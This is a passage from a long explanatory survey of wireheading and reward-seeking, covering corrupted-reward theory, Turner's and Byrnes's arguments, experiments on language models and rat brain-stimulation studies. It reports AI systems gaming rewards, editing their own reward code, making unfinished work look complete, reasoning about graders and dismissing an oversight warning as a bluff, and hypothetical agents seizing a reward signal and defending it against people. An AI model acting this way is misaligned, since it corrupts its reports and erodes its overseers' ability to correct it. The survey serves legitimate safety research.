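They first prove a "no free lunch" theorem. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the true reward function. If every true reward function and every distortion is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the distortions produce the same readings. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a policy that averages 0.9 in one averages 0.1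 in the other.

The agent therefore has to assume something about the distortions, such as that they are rare. Even this may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a robot's reward reads 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and the true reward is 0 whenever a reading is false. Only the shower's reading is false. If the robot gives each reading a 10% chance of being false, it expects a true reward of 0.72 in the kitchen and 0.9 in the shower, so it moves into the shower and gets a true reward of 0. Staying there doesn't reveal the mistake, because the reading remains 1. A robot that gave the perfect reading a 30% chance of being false would expect only 0.7 from the shower and would stay in the kitchen, but that would be the wrong choice if the shower's reading were accurate. In both cases the choice depends on the robot's prior beliefs, which the rewards it observes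 can't correct.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen even when there are few corrupt states, high true rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. For an environment with n states that might be corrupt, they construct cases where an agent that uses reward as evidence and a reward maximizer both lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

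The problem arises because the robot learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If it could ask a person in the kitchen about the shower, the short circuit wouldn't affect the answer. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each one either from a state that the designers have made safe or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, observing each reward from three states is enough, because the correct observations will outnumber any false one.

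An ordinary reinforcement learner has only one viewpoint on each state. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations, or stories that convey human values, could realistically provide enough viewpoints. Watching what people do is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about states near its current one.

This result assumes the distortions are fixed features of the states. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can change them, for example by building a delusion box around itself. If the robot carried its short-circuited sensor from the shower into the kitchen, every viewpoint would be corrupt, so voting would not help.

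When cross-checking is impossible, they propose a quantilising agent, which picks at random among the states whose reward reading is above a threshold δ. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the agent will probably pick a good one. Under the same easy conditions, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, its average loss is no more than about 0.06 per step. They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a reward reading of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

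| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three cases because it spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilising agent did much better when there were several goals, but its results varied widely between runs because each run depended on a random choice of where to stay. Softmax Q-learning, which also randomizes its choices, averaged at most 0.11, so randomizing is not enough by itself. A quantilising agent could still wirehead by chance, though Everitt and colleagues think this is less likely if wireheading requires a rare and deliberate sequence of actions.

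### Value reinforcement learning

The shower robot found a false reading that was already there, but the agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) can falsify its own evidence. This agent is uncertain about the true utility function, which scores states of the world, and tries to learn it from reward. In a chess game, for example, a judge who knows the true function issues a reward that matches the result, but the agent can alter the sensor that receives it.

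Uncertainty about the goal isn't enough to prevent wireheading. In one example, a chess agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the sensible hypothesis that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the odd hypothesis that it is worth 1. Under both hypotheses, the neutral position is worth 0. Without wireheading, a loss has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position.

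But the agent could also lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. If it treats that report as genuine, a reward of 1 after a loss proves the odd hypothesis. The agent can foresee this conclusion, so it values the plan at 1 and deliberately loses. Everitt and Hutter show that without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

Their constraint compares two probabilities that the agent can already compute:

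- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, taking any change to its sensor into account.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given its uncertainty about the goal.

The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor unaltered, both assign a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. After a loss with the sensor altered, B assigns a probability of 1 to a reward of 1, while C still assigns it 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. The designers don't have to list the ways in which the agent might tamper.

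For any permitted action a, the value then simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where the sum runs over states s and possible utility functions u, and C(u) is the agent's present probability for u. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. In the chess example it prefers the neutral position, at 0, to the loss, at −1/3.

The agent can still learn, because the constraint restricts only the average of what it expects to believe after an action. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is to contain milk, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door would violate the constraint.

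The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent takes one action and receives one reward.
- B and C agree in every state where the sensor is honest.
- At least one action satisfies the constraint.

To show that the agent will also learn the right goal, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it. The shower robot breaks this assumption because it short-circuits its sensor by accident and could take the false reading as genuine. The constraint therefore deals with tampering that the agent foresees, but faults it can't recognize need something like cross-checking. Another gap is that some utility functions might directly favour a state with an altered sensor. An agent that considered such a function probable could tamper without faking any evidence.

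Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor behaviours. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. There were ten possible utility functions, and the agent could go straight to any state. The reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent worked out C from B using two states where the researchers knew the sensor was accurate. It then chose only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. This shows that the method can work when the designers can identify a few such states, but the test did not involve sequences of actions or complex perception.

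An agent may also influence its evidence through people, even when its sensor works perfectly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions an algorithm that is rewarded when a user enters the right password, so it has a reason to tell the user the password while asking for it. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if such manipulation is impossible. With such a process, learning a reward function resembles ordinary Bayesian updating. The paper also defines a weaker property, "unriggable".

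*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) addresses the problem of false evidence by defining the objective on the actual state of the person the AI is supposed to care for, instead of on reports about that person. It tests this objective in a small model against a false report and a hidden observation, and derives the largest share of report-based signal the objective can tolerate. The model assumes that the AI has already identified the person, the need and the consequences of an action. Whether a large neural network would form such a description internally is an open question.

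### Whether a captured reward will last

An agent already receiving maximum reward can improve its position only by making that reward more secure. Cohen thinks that an agent able to raise its chance of receiving maximum reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would do so, then look for the next opportunity. According to the article in The Decoder, the remaining dangers include asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce them.

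The value of such an improvement depends on how much future reward the agent counts. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 at each of T further steps, weights them equally, and would lose them all if the danger occurred. Reducing the risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ is then worth 9 × 10⁻⁷ × T. For T = 1,000 this is about a thousandth of one step's reward, but for T = 1 billion it is the reward from 900 steps.

These gains lead to endless defence only if the agent loses no reward by building defences. Consider an agent with a 1% risk and a million steps ahead of it, where each new layer reduces the remaining risk tenfold but uses up one step of reward. The first layer saves an expected 9,000 steps of reward, and the next three save 900, 90 and 9. A fifth would save only 0.9, less than the one step it uses up, so the agent should stop at four. With a billion steps ahead, a thousand times as many, it should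 build only three more.

Cohen's agent keeps acting because its machines can build defences while the camera goes on showing it a 1. Designers could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of energy the agent uses, which might discourage it from seizing the reward. But if it seizes the signal downstream of where the penalty is subtracted, it can remove the penalty along with everything else.

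A limit on the reward per step keeps the agent from pursuing ever larger numbers, but doesn't by itself make it stop, because it can still gain a little by making the maximum more certain. A limit on total reward is more effective. If only the first 1,000 points count, the agent has nothing left to protect once it has collected them, unless it keeps doubting its count, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. Treating very small differences in value as ties would also eventually stop it. Rounding could do this by accident. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the closest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so an agent that stored its probability of keeping the reward this way could not register much smaller risks of losing it. It could register them if it stored the risk itself.

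Defences can also be dangerous. Suppose the remaining risk is one in a million. A project that would reduce it tenfold is a bad idea if it has a one in 100,000 chance of provoking people into cutting the wire. The agent should therefore become more selective about defences as it becomes more secure, and stop adding them when every available one is riskier than the danger it would remove.

The same reasoning applies to changes the agent might make to itself. One of Cohen's interviewers objected that an agent capable of building a comet defence could much more easily alter its own memory, so it might do that first. Cohen replied that altering memory could not secure the reward on its own, since people might switch the computer off the next day. An agent nearly certain of maximum reward also has good reason to avoid untried changes to its own hardware. A second interviewer compared this to people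 performing surgery on their own brains, and Cohen agreed. The first interviewer found the comparison weak, since changing a line of code probably takes less sophistication than taking over the world. If Cohen is right, small doubts about the future count against the last step in the LessWrong argument, where the agent rewrites its reward function and loses any reason to plan. But Cohen's reply assumes that the agent judges the rewrite by its present standard. The hedonistic chess agent would use the standard it would have afterwards, so it could still see a clear gain.

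Cohen and Hutter's claim that the agent would take all usable energy therefore requires more than a small, lasting doubt. The agent must also always be able to find another useful defence, build it without losing reward, and take the energy for it without provoking a greater threat. Taking the energy is safe enough only if people can no longer seriously harm the agent, as Cohen and Hutter assume. Even then, an agent that became convinced of its safety, as AIXI does after surviving long enough, would have less and less reason to keep building.

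## Whether training with reward produces an agent that seeks reward

The agents in the arguments so far choose actions by the reward they expect. A designer can program a planner to do this directly, but training a neural network only adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. Researchers then have to find out what the trained network aims at.

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that people maximize their reward signal also doubted that networks do. The commenter called the algorithm that adjusts the weights "really dull" and said it stays dull however clever the network becomes. The commenter argued that this algorithm is a tool for building the AI and not really part of it, so a clever network would have no reason to press its reward button unless it wanted to change itself in exactly the way the reward would change it.

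### What a reward changes

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, generalizes this objection to policy-gradient learners such as PPO. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He disagrees with what he describes as a common expectation that capable learners will become reward optimizers.

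In one example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about trash and cans at that moment, so each press strengthens tendencies such as grabbing trash in the centre of its view. The robot may later learn what the button does, and it can then work out that pressing the button itself would make it do so more often in future. But it has never earned a reward by thinking about rewards, so its training has given it no motive to press the button.

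The argument depends on what the robot tries during training, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the dish-washing robot chooses between washing, which earns 0.6, and taping the button, which earns 1. A basic policy-gradient method keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, one update changes an action's score by

α × p × (r − r̄),

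where α is the step size, p is the action's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Taping earns more than the average, so its score rises, but only in proportion to how often the robot tapes. With α = 0.1, following the average update gives these figures:

| Chance of taping at the start | Updates until taping is as likely as washing |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,350 |
| 0.01% | About 125,000 |
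| One in a million | About 12.5 million |
| 0 | Never |

The method favours the shortcut in every row but the last. But if the robot rarely tapes, training may end before the shortcut makes any difference.

Textbook proofs that a learner will find the reward-maximizing policy assume that it explores thoroughly. Turner points out that this is a strong assumption. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, a learner that met the proofs' conditions would eventually travel there to take it. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so its designers would not let it explore that way. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, because it maximizes reward by definition, but he sees no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

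Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally, and the training record alone isn't enough to determine which of these the robot seeks.

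Turner adds that a robot that cares about clearing trash would have a reason not to press the button. It could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about presses instead, and that the trash would then stay on the floor. The realistic chess agent reasoned the same way when it refused to rewrite its utility function. But this motive could also lead to a fight with people over the button, even though the robot wouldn't want reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably want control of the button to keep anyone from changing its values.

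In his essay, Turner concedes that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would be more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it. He acknowledges that some people strongly value reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent learners to value it weakly. He also notes that he had not analysed systems that learn from text before reward training begins, as nearly all current language models do.

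### Learned desires and the first dose

Turner's argument covers learners that don't plan with an explicit model, and Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* reaches a similar conclusion about learners that do. Byrnes's agent builds a predictive model of the world and learns from experience how much reward to expect from the things in it. It can't look up the reward for an imagined plan, so it judges the plan by these learned expectations, which Byrnes calls desires. A separate, simple process corrects the desires whenever the actual reward differs from what was expected. The system as a whole is built to maximize reward, but the part that plans pursues its current desires.

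Byrnes thinks one of those desires could be for reward itself. He distinguishes a weak drive, where the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong drive, where it wants nothing else. Which one forms depends partly on the order in which the agent learns things. Once one idea predicts a reward accurately, there is no prediction error left to correct, so a second idea that predicts the same reward gains no appeal. Psychologists call this blocking. For example, a child who has learned to want candy doesn't start wanting the brain signals that candy causes after finding out about them.

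The dish-washing robot can illustrate this with a learner that adds up a weight for each thing it expects.

- If the robot first learns that a clean dish brings a reward of 1, the dish gets a weight of 1. When it later notices that a signal on the wire comes with each reward, the signal's weight stays at 0. Taping the button produces the signal without clean dishes, so the robot values that plan at 0.
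- If the robot knows about the signal from the start and learns about both equally fast, each gets a weight of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, it values taping at half of 8.1, or 4.05, against 4.74 for washing. It still washes, but only just.

Both robots change once they have taped the button. The reward now arrives without a clean dish, so the correction changes only the weight on the reward signal. The only weights that fit both kinds of experience are 1 for the signal and 0 for the dish, so with enough practice either robot stops caring about dishes. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug. Taking the drug changes a person's desires, but the person decides whether to take the first dose based on the desires they already have, and understanding how the drug works doesn't by itself create a craving. Similarly, an agent that foresees that taping the button would change what it wants can avoid the change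 by leaving the button alone.

A critic objected that this balance is delicate, because a slightly dim agent might be satisfied with videos of the button and a slightly cleverer one would notice the wire behind it. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in videos, because no reward follows them. Tampering with the wire does bring reward, so the outcome there depends on whether the agent tries it. Byrnes doesn't claim that it never will. He would not control a robot with a reward button, and thinks the robot might or might not want to grab the remote. He also expects the agent to sabotage the process that edits its desires, unless it has come to approve of that process.

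### How training could still favour reward-seeking

These arguments weaken if the agent explores widely, if thinking about reward helps it earn more, or if it knows about reward before training starts.

As the table shows, a robot that tapes on 1% of its choices while exploring is hooked on taping within a couple of thousand updates. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the general pattern "rich-get-richer," meaning that what a model finally learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Access to a shortcut doesn't determine what an agent learns, however. Metoyer's agents had such access but learned little beyond near-random behavior with an occasional reset.

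*Physics of RL*, a mathematical post from March 2026 written partly in answer to Turner, examines the advantage of thinking about reward. It divides a model's attempts at each task into those that reason about what the grader wants and those that rely on a skill specific to the task. Success makes either approach more common, and practice makes it more effective. Some of what the model learns in one task carries over to others. Reasoning about the grader can prevail if it works better from the start, or if it improves faster, provided the specific skills don't catch up first.

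Training on many tasks favours the general habit. In the earlier calculation, an action with a starting probability of one in a million needed 12.5 million updates to become common. A habit that earned the same advantage in 1,000 tasks would need only 12,500 rounds if everything the model learned in one task carried over to the rest. A skill that is useful in only one task doesn't get this speedup. In the post's simulations, a reward-seeking habit that starts out rarer needs more varied training to take over, and the boundary between taking over and failing to do so is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

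The result depends on the generous assumptions, largely acknowledged in the post, that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. A commenter pointed out that the model also leaves out the effort this reasoning takes. If a system has to be good at a task before thinking about the grader can help, it may do better to improve at the task and skip the extra reasoning.

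Turner has dropped one of his arguments because of the last reply, that a model can learn about reward from text. In 2022 he argued that a system would settle on its main goals before it knew that rewards existed. But language models, like the robot that knew about the wire from the start, already understand reward when reward training begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. Turner also suspects that models have learned a stereotype of clever AIs that always chase reward, and may imitate it. He still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself turn a system into a reward optimizer.

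### Reward hacking without a wish for reward

The dish-washing robot may hack its reward by hiding plates or wirehead by soldering the wire, but neither act reveals its motive. To show that it seeks reward, researchers would have to change only its beliefs about what the owner rewards and see whether its behavior changes to match.

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, and some of it suggests that the systems were not maximizing reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of safety gridworlds. In one, Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. All four models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of observed reward this way but close to zero on the hidden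 score for progress.

A different model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps with no training on the game. It averaged 24 points of observed reward and 48 on the hidden score. Laps gave at least as much observed reward as the loop, so the trained models gained no extra reward by cheating. They found the loop immediately, training reinforced it, and they never sampled laps. This fits Turner's description of training better than it fits a search for the highest reward.

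The failure was hard to fix. In Absent Supervisor, where an agent loses points for taking a forbidden shortcut only while a supervisor is present, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the behavior but did not prevent it. Finer-grained credit for individual steps made no difference. A small entropy bonus had no effect on the loop or the shortcut, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. The 14-billion-parameter model narrowed the gap between observed and hidden scores, to about 40 and 25 points, but still took the shortcut. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both measures with no such gap, so the reward training produced it.

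Models did poorly in these games partly because they misunderstood the task, which the prompts in the main tests did not describe. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. In Island Navigation, the smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which ended the episode. They lost a point for each step, so dying quickly scored better than wandering for a long time, and training reinforced the mistake. Reward training produced self-destruction in this case, but without wireheading. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs did learn to reach the real goal.

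Commercial models have shown reward hacking too, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In a discussion below Turner's essay, one reviewer cited a model that hacked its tests as a real case of reward-seeking, but Turner calls such behavior specification gaming, because the model found an unintended solution and did not tamper with the reward signal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model may always skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without thinking about reward. A model that does think about reward may also behave well, if it believes that graders reward good behavior.

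### Tampering with the signal

There is much less evidence of wireheading. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which language models occasionally rewrote their own reward functions. The training tasks progressed from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The trained model then edited its reward code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, while a comparison model not trained on these tasks never did.

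Turner takes the result as support for his view, because the models almost never tampered with their reward when they plainly could. The rare exceptions still matter because the model had not been trained on that shortcut, so keeping the reward code out of reach during training would not have ruled out tampering later. But they are weak evidence about motive, since a model that has learned to edit a checklist may edit a reward file for the same reason, without any interest in the reward value.

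Çağatan and Zhao's Tomato Watering game is closer to a delusion box. The agent is supposed to water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. They tested only untrained models on this game.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

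The gaps are consistent with three of the models using the bucket. But the prompt explained neither the bucket nor the reward, so a model could have used the bucket without understanding its effect. None of the models received reward training on this game, so the scores don't show whether training would make them use the bucket more.

Training reinforced control of the reward signal in the self-grading models, but this does not show whether a model would pursue the signal in settings where nobody trained it to.

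### Do models act on what they think graders want?

Researchers have recently begun to study the motive directly, mostly in OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved at different points in its reward training, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common as reward training went on, in tests of both ability and alignment. In one test it rose even though the reasoning stayed about the same length.

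Successful reward hacking remained very low throughout the same stretch of training, so the increase in thinking about rewards didn't simply reflect more cheating. Nor did this increase consistently change the model's behavior. In a test that invited o3 to give a safety board false answers, it increasingly reasoned about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misbehavior ended near where it started.

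Safety training had mixed effects. In a test on falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 55% of samples to 3%, and misbehavior fell from 95% to under 1%. The drop in metagaming is ambiguous, because the model may still have had such thoughts but stopped writing them down. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%, and in a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, it rose from 24% to 55%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns.

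A model's written mention of reward is weak evidence that it seeks reward. Turner notes that a model that writes "to get a higher reward" may mean only that it wants to do well, or may be repeating how people write about AIs. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these readings.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a user asks for, say, an odd number, while a stray piece of data in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones. Versions of o3 from late in reward training followed this hint more often than early versions or the released model. They followed it when the data field was called "reward", "score" or "grade" but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so they were not just copying whatever stood out. They sometimes followed it even when the prompt called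 this misaligned, or warned that a person would read the reasoning of any response that broke the instructions. In some of those cases the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

A prompt like this is an odd thing to find in a conversation, and a model may reasonably suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They train two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is

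grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops).

If the copies wrote comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its developer would have a negative gap. The developer's preference has to oppose the graders' because otherwise a model that had read that graders like comprehensions might write more of them because it assumed that users liked them too, or because it had seen the term often.

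Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed small. The same pattern appeared when more was at stake. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or finished tasks, while the early version's behavior depended on this much less.

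The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, against 33 for the unmodified model. The 33-point gap means that the model already leaned toward the grader without any special training in hacking. A second reward hacker, built on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

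This is the strongest evidence so far that reward training can make a model act on its beliefs about reward, and it also confirms that text alone can supply those beliefs. It covers one developer's training run in detail, and only versions from before safety training. Højmark and colleagues cite related findings from system cards, the reports that accompany Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment was open to exploitation, and this could affect its behavior. These findings concern awareness and don't measure how far the models would go to please a grader.

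Some observers doubt that the behavior is goal-directed. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a discussion on LessWrong, one writer argues that a Claude model acts as if obeying an overpowering urge, because it fails to draw conclusions that a system trying to satisfy its user, or even to fool a judge, would draw. A researcher replied that the experiment with opposing beliefs was meant to settle this question. The experiment shows that behavior changes with beliefs about the grader, which a fixed urge would not explain. But a model with a trained urge to do whatever graders like would produce the same result.

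### From pleasing a grader to seizing the signal

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking so that it includes models that want a grader's approval only as a means, for example to avoid modification. A model that wants reward for its own sake might be content with a high score, while one that uses reward to protect another goal would behave well only as long as doing so served that goal. Commenters on the toy environment disagreed about whether the hint could distinguish the two kinds of model. One argued that a model with a hidden goal would not reveal itself for such a small reward. Another replied that it might correctly expect no serious consequences.

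Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra steps of reasoning, but argues that the same is true of several related goals. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which its author describes as speculation, distinguishes the classic reward-seeker, which wants high reward in the current episode, from a variant that wants training to reinforce each of its actions. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* adds systems that want reward for every model that shares their weights. A system that cares only about the current episode resembles BoMAI and has little reason to build lasting defences, while one that cares about later episodes has much more reason to do so.

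None of the tests on o3 gave the model a way to set its own reward, so they can't show whether it would use one or protect it afterward. Many language models also have no reward signal to seize once they are in use, though they could still act on what they imagine a grader would like.

Turner has said he would be proved wrong if ordinary training produced a system that, when given a clear choice between more reward and completing the task, chose more reward at least 70% of the time across varied settings. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, not just find unintended ways to complete the task.

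## Animals, addiction and the evolutionary argument

The LessWrong claims about natural selection and heroin addicts both depend on what animals do when they can trigger their own reward. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s.

### Rats with a lever

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a current through an electrode in its brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the current was on for three hours and then off for half an hour. The researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain. According to SimpleStudy, a student revision site, these rats pressed the lever in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off.

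This measure does not show how fast the rats pressed, since one press in an interval counts the same as fifty. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates, which varied greatly with electrode position.

| Electrode position | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any, with no current, after the first hour | About 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400–1,100 |
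| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and other bodily needs. In an early survey of 76 brain sites, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 made no difference to their behavior.

The rats would also work and endure pain for the current. They learned a maze to reach the pedal, and they ran it faster on the first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation. In another test, a rat had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to reach the next few stimulations. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food.

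Some rats seemed never to get enough stimulation. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Forebrain stimulation had a different effect. A rat with a forebrain electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal all day.

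These rats controlled their reward but could not make it constant. Each press gave at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. The rats therefore always had a reason to prefer one action to another, so we can't infer from their persistence what an animal would do if its reward stayed at the maximum whatever it did. In Olds's own account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the first rat in the lever box had been pressing about every five seconds, and when the current stopped it pressed only about seven more times before giving up.

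### Starvation and neglect

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, made rats choose between food and electrical brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during a daily one-hour session, when a second lever offered stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of this field, also describes rats that choose stimulation over food and water.

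The short session matters to the result because each minute at the stimulation lever used up part of the rat's only chance to eat. A rat with food beside it all day could press for hours and still eat during its pauses.

The rats' starvation is the closest animal parallel to the self-destruction that the LessWrong participants predicted, but it probably had a different cause. Suppose a rat presses the lever 5,000 times per session and starves after ten sessions, having made 50,000 presses. If it spent the first quarter of each session eating, it would make 3,750 presses per session and pass that total in the fourteenth session, with the rest of its life to continue. A rat that planned for the most stimulation over its lifetime would therefore eat first. These rats may have been too impatient to do so, or unable to foresee that missing meals would end their access to the lever. Under either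 explanation, they failed to protect themselves while they still had a lot of future stimulation to lose.

A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she continued despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

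At times she also begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. This resembles the hyperbolic robot that would lock its tape in a cupboard before a temptation. The case report also mentions attacks of anxiety and "virtually complete inactivity" during the last two years. The inactivity looks a little like the predicted bliss-out, but she was still adjusting the dial, and one patient with chronic pain and a damaged nervous system is weak evidence for a general rule.

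### Wanting without liking

The number of presses shows only how strongly the current makes a rat press again. The rat might enjoy each pulse, or each pulse might produce an urge for the next one. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) nonetheless credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that "liking" a reward and "wanting" it can occur separately. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward, and "wanting" is the pull that the reward, or a cue that predicts it, has on behavior, which need not be conscious. They argue that wanting depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists once took to be the brain's source of pleasure.

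Berridge and colleagues measured liking in rats by watching the animals' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. When the researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats never again ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution was put in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more liking for it.

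Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, does not increase people's ratings of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

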